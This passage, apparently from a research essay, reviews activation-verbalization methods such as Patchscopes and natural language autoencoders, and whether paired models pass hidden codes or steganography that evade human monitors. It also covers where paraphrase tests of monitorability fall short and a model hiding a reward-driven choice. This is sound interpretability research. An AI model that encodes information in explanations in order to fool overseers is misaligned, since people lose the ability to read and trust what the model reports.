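A list of tokens can't express a complicated idea, so *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets the model to write a description of an activation instead. The method runs the model on one text and saves an activation. It then runs the model on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replaces the activation at X with the saved one. The model continues as if X stood for whatever the saved activation contains.

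Researchers had Vicuna 13B describe its own activation at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from successive layers. With the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With the fourth and fifth, it described royal titles, and with the sixth, Diana herself. It seems to have started with "Wales" and gradually taken in the earlier words.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, independently developed a similar method, with prompts that ask the model to repeat or summarise an inserted message. They tested it on descriptions of a game world, where the model had to say which of two states an object was in. Using only the activation at the object's name, the method recovered the right state 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time, so 60% is only a little better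 than chance.

Since the model writes fluent text whatever we insert, Chen and colleagues also score each word of a description by how much the insertion raised its probability:

$$\text{relevance} = P(\text{word} \mid \text{with insertion}) - P(\text{word} \mid \text{without insertion})$$

If a description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the score might be high for "Mount Everest" and low for the rest, which the model could have added because those words often follow the name.

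Such additions can even override the activation. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, had models read about purple broccoli, then inserted the activation for "broccoli" into a question about whether X was green or purple. The models often answered "green". Across four models, strong usual associations, like that between broccoli and green, made the explanations 18.84% less faithful on average. This kind of mistake would hide an odd association. If we inserted the activation for "lack" and asked for its meaning, the model might well answer "absence" because that's the usual definition, whether or not the activation also pointed to brevity.

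Gong and colleagues reduce the problem by asking the same question about the plain word and subtracting the result:

$$\text{scores} = (1 + \alpha)\,\text{scores}_{\text{inserted}} - \alpha\,\text{scores}_{\text{plain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This improved performance by up to 33% in relative terms. It wouldn't necessarily help with "lack", though, because an association that the plain word already has would be in both sets of scores, and the correction could remove it.

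A description can also be right without revealing anything about the model's internals. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B only the original text and the question. On six kinds of facts, it answered 64% correctly, compared with 38% for Patchscopes, even though Patchscopes got credit if the answer appeared after insertion at any layer. In other tests, when the model under study lacked the answer, the model that wrote the descriptions filled them with its own knowledge.

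These methods can still help find candidates. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, used a version of Patchscopes on soft prompts and often got accurate descriptions of the task, especially when the soft prompt worked well. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) separates proposing a description from checking it. The check compares the description's representation with the activation, regardless of how likely the model was to write that description, so a phrase isn't chosen just because it's familiar.

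### Why a definition can differ from an effect

Asking a model what "lack" means to it would be simpler, but its answer may not match how it responds to the word, because nothing in training directly requires the two to agree. A question about a word's meaning resembles text in dictionaries and lessons, so the model will most likely give the usual definition. "Give me a lack answer" resembles very little in ordinary text, so the model responds with whatever the word happens to make more likely in that context.

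Models can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but often failed to recognise, produce or edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. Newer models may do better.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) looked at the problem more directly by comparing models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they gave to words. It also compared each model's answers with other models' probabilities. This control is useful because models trained on similar text often agree, so a model's answers are evidence of self-knowledge only if they match its own probabilities better than they match other models'. The paper did not find this advantage in the models it tested.

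A model's false explanation of a word can also be useful. Gemma wrongly described its new word as Ancient Greek for "not", but that description led to "lack", which worked. Such explanations are therefore a good source of candidate words, even though they are poor evidence that any candidate works.

### A shared meaning or a confused model?

An odd word could shorten answers just because it confuses the model. Experiments on whether models can detect changes to their own activations show how easily a general disturbance can be mistaken for a more specific effect. Researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that adding the vector made small models more likely to answer "yes", but it increased "yes" answers to control questions by practically the same amount, so the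 models had become more inclined to say "yes" to any question.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a related problem in four open models. The models often reported an injection when the prompt had pushed them towards a concept but nobody had changed their activations. This happened even when they were instructed to tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports track whether something is unusual, rather than specifically whether someone has interfered. They also cite work by Lederman and Mahowald showing that models could tell something was wrong but not which concept was involved.

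"Lack" needs the same scrutiny. If confusion explains the effect, random nouns and nonwords should also shorten answers, and the short answers should be worse than those the model gives when asked for "a short answer". The tiramisu recipes are only anecdotal evidence, and they are mixed. Gemma wrote "Okay" twice before the ingredients and left out the eggs and sugar. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro answered the same request by describing how to dip the ladyfingers, layer them with mascarpone, eggs and sugar, chill the dish and top it with cocoa. That reads like a normal short answer, while Gemma's could be either terse or slightly broken.

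Computing the KL divergence in both directions would also help, since occasional nonsense would show up mainly in the divergence from "lack" to "short".

Another test is to negate the word. If "lack" means "short" to a model, the prompt "Give me an answer which is not lack" should not shorten its answers, but a word that merely disrupts the model's output would probably still shorten them. The test should include "not short" for comparison, because models handle negation imperfectly even with concepts they have learned. When prompts negated Hewitt and colleagues' new words, the words still closed about 24% of the gap on average, or 11% after training that included negated requests.

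One could also show the model a long and a short answer to the same question and ask which is more "lack", so that it has to use the word without acting on it. The order of the answers should vary, and the question should be repeated with random nouns in place of "lack", in case the model prefers one length whatever the word. If it picked the short answer only for "lack" and for words like "brief", confusion would be a poor explanation for the short answers that "lack" triggers. If it chose at random, "lack" might still reliably trigger short answers, but there would be little reason to say that it means "short" to the model.

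## What happens when a model's activations are translated into English?

Methods like Patchscopes turn an activation into a fluent description, but a fluent description can still leave out most of the information in the activation. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method that scores each description. One model describes an activation, and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description's score.

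An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and then reproduce the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is English text, at most about 500 tokens long. People who check models for hidden problems will read this text as English, but the score depends only on how well the second model can reproduce the input from it.

### The round trip

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three copies of one language model. The *target*, which never changes, supplies the activations. The *verbalizer* turns the activations into English descriptions, which Anthropic calls explanations. The *reconstructor* rebuilds the activations from those descriptions.

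The verbalizer's prompt is a request for a description in which the activation replaces a placeholder's embedding, much as in Patchscopes. The activation is first multiplied by a constant, which in the open models makes it much larger than an ordinary embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the layers that can use it. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

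The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, which was about two thirds of the way up in the main Claude experiments. It processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt and takes the activation at the last token. It then multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this last step is necessary because a model that has just read a description of a text is in a different state from one that has just read the text itself. The learned step converts the first kind of state into the second.

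Write $h$ for an activation, $z$ for an explanation, $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor. Training tries to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Since this number is hard to interpret by itself, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

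$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the error from guessing that average every time. An FVE of 0.7 therefore means that the reconstructor makes 30% of the error that constant guessing would make. It doesn't mean that 70% of an explanation is true, because the formula compares vectors and never looks at what the text claims.

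### Training the pair

Plain copies of the target model can't do these jobs. A copy used as the verbalizer writes nonsense because it wasn't trained to take an activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*, training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

To make the summaries, the researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One text, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". In its summary, Claude noted, among other things, that the title had to be completed. The verbalizer learns to write such a summary from the target model's activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the fraction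 of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude has no access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what they contain. But it writes them in ordinary English, so the words start out with roughly their ordinary meanings.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the explanations that gave closer reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the original activation more accurately. The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

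A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. Leaving out some details, the verbalizer's training maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(V \,\|\, V_0)$$

where $V_0$ is the verbalizer just after the warm start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the KL divergence between the two verbalizers' probabilities for the next token. It makes garbled text costly, because the original verbalizer would almost never have written it. But the penalty has no separate term for truth or for whether a word keeps its usual meaning.

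### Why an odd word could help

Chalnev's independent version of the method, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, shows that this kind of training rewards text that puts the model in a state similar to the original one, whether or not the text says what the activation means. In one example, the target model's input was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. That may be close enough for the reconstructor, since most of the situation is the same.

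An odd association could be useful in the same way. The reconstructor starts out as a copy of the target's layers, so a word that has an unusual effect on the target's activations will probably have a similar effect on the reconstructor's. The verbalizer is another copy of the target and may already tend to use the word. The two models could therefore use the association without inventing a code or having anything to hide.

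Suppose that "lack" pushes a target's activations towards brevity, and that the target is about to write a short recipe. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the activation have only two dimensions, 0.8 for cooking and 0.6 for brevity. The reconstructor might respond to three explanations as follows:

| Explanation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "A recipe for an Italian dessert" | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
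| "A recipe for an Italian dessert with a lack of eggs" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.13 |
| "A short recipe for an Italian dessert" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

Adding "a lack of eggs" cuts the error by about two thirds, so training would favour the second explanation. A person would conclude that the model was thinking about a missing ingredient, but the phrase only conveyed that the answer would be short. The drift penalty would do little to prevent this, because "a lack of eggs" is good English.

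The plain word "short" does even better than "lack" in this example, which is a weakness in the argument. The verbalizer might still use "lack" if it rarely tried "short" in that position, or if "short" also pushed the activation towards something irrelevant, such as height. Odd words are most likely to be useful where no ordinary word fits well.

Other steps could fail too. Gemma suggested "lack" when asked about a vector that made its answers short, but this is only a partial precedent because the vector was a specially trained embedding, not an activation from ordinary text. The link between "lack" and brevity might also arise in the target's upper layers, which the reconstructor doesn't have, or it might disappear when training changes the reconstructor.

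An NLA could use "lack" to mean brevity, and the reward wouldn't discourage it, but no study has observed this or shown that an explanation depends on any other preexisting association of this kind.

### Codes that a pair invents

Researchers have observed a related problem in small artificial settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) generated texts by filling the slots of a fixed template, so it was always clear which statements about a text were true. Dingeto then trained verbalizer–reconstructor pairs on the activations, changed one claim at a time in the verbalizers' explanations, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse.

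In all five runs with standard training, the pair came to depend on some false wording. In one case, the wording described a part of the text that the target had not yet reached. The activation couldn't have contained that information, and the pair was using that wording to transmit something else.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's explanations. With the original reconstructor, the reconstruction had depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the affected slots. With the replacement, it depended on only 8% to 23% of them, though it still depended on the true claims. The false wording therefore worked mainly within the original pair, as we would expect of a code the two had developed together.

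This replacement test probably wouldn't detect the "lack" problem. If the new reconstructor also started as a copy of the target, it would inherit the same association and could use the word just as well. Detecting a preexisting association requires a model that doesn't share it, and we usually don't know in advance which models don't.

### Rewriting the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations for hidden information by rewriting them and measuring how much FVE fell. If an explanation depends on peculiar word choices, a rewrite that keeps only its ordinary meaning should make the reconstruction much worse.

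Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French each reduced FVE only slightly. If the pair were gradually developing a code, we might expect these drops to grow during training, but they didn't. Both removing contradictory claims and cutting explanations to two or three sentences reduced FVE substantially. But these changes remove information that a reader could see, so the larger drops aren't good evidence of hidden information.

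The French test is the most relevant to "lack", because translation replaces nearly every English word. If the reconstructor relied on an odd effect of the English word, a French word for absence might not have that effect. FVE dropped only slightly, so it's unlikely that the reconstruction depends mainly on such words. The test is less conclusive if the target associates brevity with the idea of absence, since that association could carry over into French.

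Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and expected to find a private dialect. Another model reworded the explanations of 60 conversations while keeping their meaning. Denamganaï measured how far each rewording moved the rebuilt activation, as a percentage of how far it would move if the explanation were replaced with one from a different conversation. The median was 2.1%, so Denamganaï did not find the expected dialect.

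Shuffling all the words of an explanation moved the rebuilt activation by 15.2%. Denamganaï suggests that any convention the pair shares must therefore concern word order. That seems too strong, since shuffling an English sentence also destroys much of its ordinary meaning.

### What the rewriting tests could miss

Although the median was 2.1%, 5% of the rewordings in Denamganaï's test moved the rebuilt activation by more than a quarter of the distance to another conversation's explanation. A judge model had accepted these rewordings as having the same meaning, and Denamganaï reports that the ones that cause large shifts can't be identified by reading them. Those rewordings might have removed a word that the reconstructor was using in an odd way, or changed the meaning too slightly for the judge to detect. The test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

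Single words also have very little effect on the FVE. In the same NLA, replacing one token moved the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the original. In the recipe example, "a lack of eggs" moved it by 16 degrees, which now looks too large. A real machine-only synonym could mislead a reader completely, even if the FVE barely changed when a paraphraser removed it.

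Dingeto's tests of a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA support the same conclusion. Its reconstructions held up under paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words. Most of the score seems to come from the text's general topic, which any decent paraphrase preserves. So a good result on a paraphrase test is mostly evidence that the general topic is expressed in ordinary English, and is weak evidence about individual words.

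The small effect of single words also weakens the original worry. Explanations of the same activation differ in many ways at once, so the other differences would often drown out a slight advantage from one odd word. Training could still pick up the advantage if it were consistent over many examples, but it would be much more likely to pick up strong associations than faint ones.

The test also depends on which model does the paraphrasing. Denamganaï used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which shares its original training with the model behind the verbalizer, and acknowledges that the test can't rule out conventions from that shared training. If both models associated "lack" with brevity, the paraphraser might keep the word or choose another with the same odd effect. A person, or a model trained on quite different text, might do neither. Using several unrelated paraphrasers would make the test harder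 to pass by accident. They could also be placed between the verbalizer and the reconstructor during training, so that the verbalizer gets no reward for wording whose effect is lost when it is paraphrased.

### Editing an explanation to steer the model

Rewriting tests check whether other words can replace the verbalizer's words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing the ordinary meaning of an explanation changes the target model's behaviour to match.

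In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

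$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

They then added this difference to the target's activation at the line break, with a factor $\alpha$ setting its strength:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA used the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The poor results in Opus may therefore be due more to the choice of layer than to the words.

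The couplet is only moderately good evidence that the explanation captured a plan, because the edit contained "mouse" and might just have made that word more likely. The second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt showed Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random *odd* number. Opus almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanation of one activation in the system prompt so that it described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector, even though the edit didn't tell the model to give an odd number.

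Opus's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the edit acts much like a new instruction that penalises even numbers, so the activation affects the choice without necessarily being a belief. Either reading supports the view that "penalty" had roughly its ordinary meaning for the reconstructor and the target. If such words had arbitrary meanings for the reconstructor, the edit probably would not have pushed the answers in the predicted direction.

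These edits are weaker evidence about the rest of the text. The researchers chose to edit words whose ordinary senses predicted a particular result, and left nearly everything else the same. The subtraction cancels much of what the unchanged words contribute, including any odd effects. Learning about "lack" would require editing "lack" itself. If removing "a lack of eggs" from an explanation produced a vector that made the recipe longer without adding any eggs, that would be good evidence of the hidden sense.

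### When the text stops being English

In some early training runs without the warm start, the verbalizer's text became garbled while FVE went up. The reconstructor could evidently reconstruct activations better from the garbled text than from the verbalizer's earlier text. This is the clearest sign that a rising FVE doesn't guarantee readable explanations, let alone ones that mean what they appear to mean.

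Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the warm start for this reason and haven't seen the problem since. They still think that enough training would probably lead to steganography, and their explanations become steadily less well written as training continues. They normally take the logarithm of the reconstruction error in the verbalizer's reward. When they left the logarithm out in informal experiments, training was slower but the text was clearer at the same FVE. So the readability of the explanations depends partly on technical choices unrelated to meaning.

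The warm start also has a lasting influence on what the verbalizer writes. The style of Claude's summaries persists throughout training, and the implausible claims in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* came from a pair whose warm start had used implausible summaries. Reinforcement learning seems to build on the pair's existing language rather than correct it. That is reassuring if the original summaries are in ordinary English, but an odd usage in them could also survive.

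### Do labelled answers fix the meaning of words?

Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers researchers already know. In *LatentQA*, researchers first prompt the target model to take on some property, such as a persona or a goal. They record an activation, pair it with a question about that property and the correct answer, and train a second model on many such examples. *Activation Oracles* (2025) credits the approach to Pan and colleagues, extends it to a much wider range of training tasks, and calls the resulting models *activation oracles*.

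Labels tie words to their human sense more directly than reconstruction does. If the prompt asks the target for short answers, the label might read "The assistant will be brief." A model that wrote "lack" instead would be penalised, and no reconstructor could make up for it. Labels also let researchers check answers. *Activation Oracles*, Anthropic's summary of this research, describes a target trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. Researchers know the word, so they can check whether the oracle names it correctly.

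An oracle differs from an NLA partly in degree, since an NLA's warm start also uses text that someone else wrote. The rest of an NLA's training has a different goal, and only the drift penalty keeps its language close to the original. An oracle's target answers stay the same throughout training.

But labels can fix the meaning only of the answers they cover. Researchers have to know what an activation should contain before they can label it, and in the interesting cases they often don't. The oracle then has to generalise from the labelled cases, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among LatentQA's limits. An oracle that has learned to use "brief" correctly for one kind of prompt might still use another word oddly when asked about a state that no label described.

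The oracle's training labels come from the prompt rather than the activation, so it is rewarded for guessing the answer even when the activation doesn't contain it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to disprove, and confidently made things up when pressed for details. Many of their apparent successes could come from paraphrasing text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better training data. These are mostly failures of accuracy, and an oracle can be wrong while using words in their ordinary sense.

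The wording of the question may be a bigger problem, because it also affects the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into activation oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Asking why an assistant had given an answer could produce a different result from asking whether it had ethical concerns. An oracle could in principle respond to a word in the question based on an association that the questioner doesn't share, and a label for the answer wouldn't reveal this. An NLA always uses the same prompt, so no question can steer its explanation towards a plausible guess.

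If the oracle starts as a copy of the target, labels also don't remove the odd associations with words that the two share. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) found that a model from a different family can describe a target's activations after learning to convert them, although models generally described their own activations better. A model from a different family would be less likely to share the target's odd associations, so a claim that both models make in the same words would deserve more trust. Agreement wouldn't prove that the words have their ordinary meaning, since some associations may be common to many models.

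## Do the translations mean what they say?

An explanation of a text about dogs might mention cats. The verbalizer may have used the word in its usual sense and made a mistake, or it may have used "cats" to pass information to the reconstructor that a person can't see. Comparing the explanation with the text shows that the claim is false, but not which of these happened. Most research on NLAs has measured how often their claims are false, and only a few experiments test whether the words have their usual meanings.

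### How often the explanations are wrong

Researchers call fluent but false claims *confabulations*, and NLAs produce many of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. They then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each explanation into claims and check them against the document. Haiku accepted 64% of the claims about a document's theme, but only 28% of those that named a person or thing and 24% of those that gave details such as quotations. These figures are approximate because Haiku sometimes misjudged a claim.

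Most of the false claims were related to the document. For example, the verbalizer generated the claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of a famous set of royal annals. The passage didn't mention it, but the claim would still have given a reader a good idea of the subject.

Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and distrusting single details. Repetition isn't independent evidence, though, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and could lead the verbalizer to the same mistake.

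Anthropic's researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that it responds only to how close a claim comes to the right activation, not to whether the claim is true, and that true claims about a text are on average the closest. Anthropic also found that the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, which fits this argument, because the share should have fallen if the reward favoured truth.

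There is good evidence that words for broad themes keep their usual meanings. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such transcripts, each with a different language, and found that the name of that language appeared repeatedly in the explanations well before the model wrote anything in it. Other foreign languages rarely appeared. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language. The word "Russian" would be unlikely to predict answers in Russian if it meant something else.

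Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence for single words in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used versions of four open models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever writing it. Explanations named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at 2.8% at most. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, so they can't have picked up a special convention for these secrets. They also can't have been merely restating the prompts, which were the same for each version and contained none of the secret words.

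### An NLA that learned from falsehoods

An NLA's language comes largely from the summaries in its warm start. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained two NLAs that differed only in these summaries. One learned from normal summaries. For the other, they told Claude to write nonsense that was related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

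The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in FVE, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible. The training also made the normal NLA less truthful. Denamganaï cites the experiment as a sign that rewarding reconstruction does not remove false claims.

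Training does remove text that carries no information. In another version of the experiment, every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every explanation, but stopped within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. A sentence that appears in every explanation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, but a false claim that changes with the text can help it do so.

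The researchers suggest two reasons why the false-start NLA did so well. One is that its explanations contained a few true fragments. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of a text correctly, even when told to make everything else up, and the last paragraph of an explanation is usually about that word. An NLA trained only on the last paragraphs of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the useful information seems to fit there. But those paragraphs also contain claims about what comes next, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the quoted word.

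The scores may also leave out some of these fragments, because the judge scored whole claims. One text broke off partway through "exercise", after "exer". The false-start NLA correctly gave "exer" as the last fragment but also described a misspelled phrase that wasn't in the text. A judge could reasonably reject that claim even though part of it was right and probably useful.

The other suggestion is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn what they indicated. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "cats" for texts about dogs and "dogs" for texts about cats. Every claim about the animal would be false, but a reconstructor that had learned the swap would lose no information. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning.

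Such regularities needn't be secret. For the text about exercise, the false-start NLA wrongly described a *book* about exercise, but any reader would still learn that the text was about exercise. The true fragments and correct themes could explain much of the result without any secret code. One could test this by giving the false explanations to a reconstructor trained only on true ones, but the experiment didn't include this test. It also covered only one small, fairly old model.

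### A code in a world with five facts

Dingeto's artificial texts make a code much easier to recognise. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, all taken from short lists. The target model's activation comes from a point after the first three have appeared but before the other two. Dingeto then changes one claim $c$ in the explanation $z$ and measures

$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

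where $z_{\neg c}$ is the explanation with only that claim changed. The score $r$ is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no closer than it would be to an unrelated activation. If the score drops by more than 0.05, the reconstruction depends on the claim.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation described her as "at the market carrying a mirror", but it still scored 0.94.

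| Claim in the explanation | Truth | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paints | Juggles | 0.14 |
| Finds a shell | Finds a bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the only true one. Someone who checked the high score and then read the explanation would have been badly misled.

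A false claim could also affect the reconstruction for other reasons, such as a general sensitivity to wording. But most of the false wording stopped affecting the reconstruction when Dingeto swapped in an independent reconstructor. The true claims still helped, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. A third reconstructor, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same result. The overall score was 0.17 to 0.38 lower with an independent reconstructor, which roughly indicates how much the code contributed.

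By contrast, Dingeto found that the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA's reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is probably too low, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But simple classifiers also recovered few specific facts from the activations, so the verbalizer seems to be adding details that aren't there, and these mostly don't affect the reconstruction. A false detail that doesn't affect the reconstruction can still mislead people, but it isn't part of a code.

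### Changing the model instead of the NLA

Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward went up because the verbalizer arranged its sentences differently, but an independent check found no more such claims than before. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations only cut the share of false claims from 75% to 69%.

The remedy that Dingeto proposes, called RECAP, changes the target model. During its training, small linear predictors try to read selected facts from its activations, and the model learns to minimise

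$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets how much that error counts. The model therefore learns to keep these facts in a form that is easy to read.

On the artificial texts, new NLAs trained on the changed models described the selected facts correctly nearly every time, and none of the five runs produced a code. In the story about Mia, the explanation now put her in the forest with a compass. The changes made the models only very slightly worse at predicting text.

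The remedy only partly worked on Pythia-160M, a small model that had already learned from real text. Of the words the verbalizer said were in the text, the share that really were rose from 6% to 44%, so more than half were still false. The reconstruction also still depended on some of the false words. It worked better to skip the explanation and use a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations directly. The probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% in a model trained without RECAP.

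Dingeto then replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still ranked true claims above these false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% without it, about the same as guessing.

RECAP helps only with facts that somebody selected in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than in the ordinary model. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. The method also doesn't give words fixed meanings. If a verbalizer used "lack" to mean brevity, RECAP could help someone check whether the activation contained brevity, but only if they had already thought to look for it.

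### Recognising an activation without getting the facts right

A good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation. Denamganaï tests whether reconstruction can also separate true claims from false ones about the same activation, using the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and 40 real conversations. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from a true account and from a false one, and the test counts how often the true account gives the closer match to the original.

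The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of different conversations. Denamganaï also had another model write false versions of the true account by changing a single claim and leaving nearly everything else the same. In one, it changed "trademark" to "copyright". Against these versions, the true account won only 60.2% of comparisons. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result could be due to chance.

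The geometry explains how both results can hold. The 1.6-degree movement caused by changing one token is small next to the existing error of 22 degrees, and it is also almost at a right angle to that error. For angles this small, we can treat the two as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error therefore grows by only about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average Denamganaï measured for rival accounts with one false claim. An account of a different conversation increased the error by almost 24 degrees, and a light paraphrase of a true account increased it by 1.78 degrees. A false account in the verbalizer's own words can therefore get a better reconstruction score than a true account in different words.

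There may still be a weak preference for truth. When Denamganaï swapped in a word without deliberately falsifying a claim, win rates were between 48% and 51%, depending on how the word was chosen. Rivals with a false claim lost somewhat more often, which was the opposite of what Denamganaï had predicted.

The 60.2% may also understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original explanation was true, although NLAs often get specific claims wrong. If the original claim was already false, the rival explanation replaced it with another false claim, and we would expect the original to win about half the time. If half of the changed claims were originally true, an overall win rate of 60.2% would imply a rate of about 70% for the comparisons between a true claim and a false one. If only a quarter were originally true, it would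 imply about 91%. Checking each original claim against the conversation before changing it would show whether the 60.2% is an underestimate.

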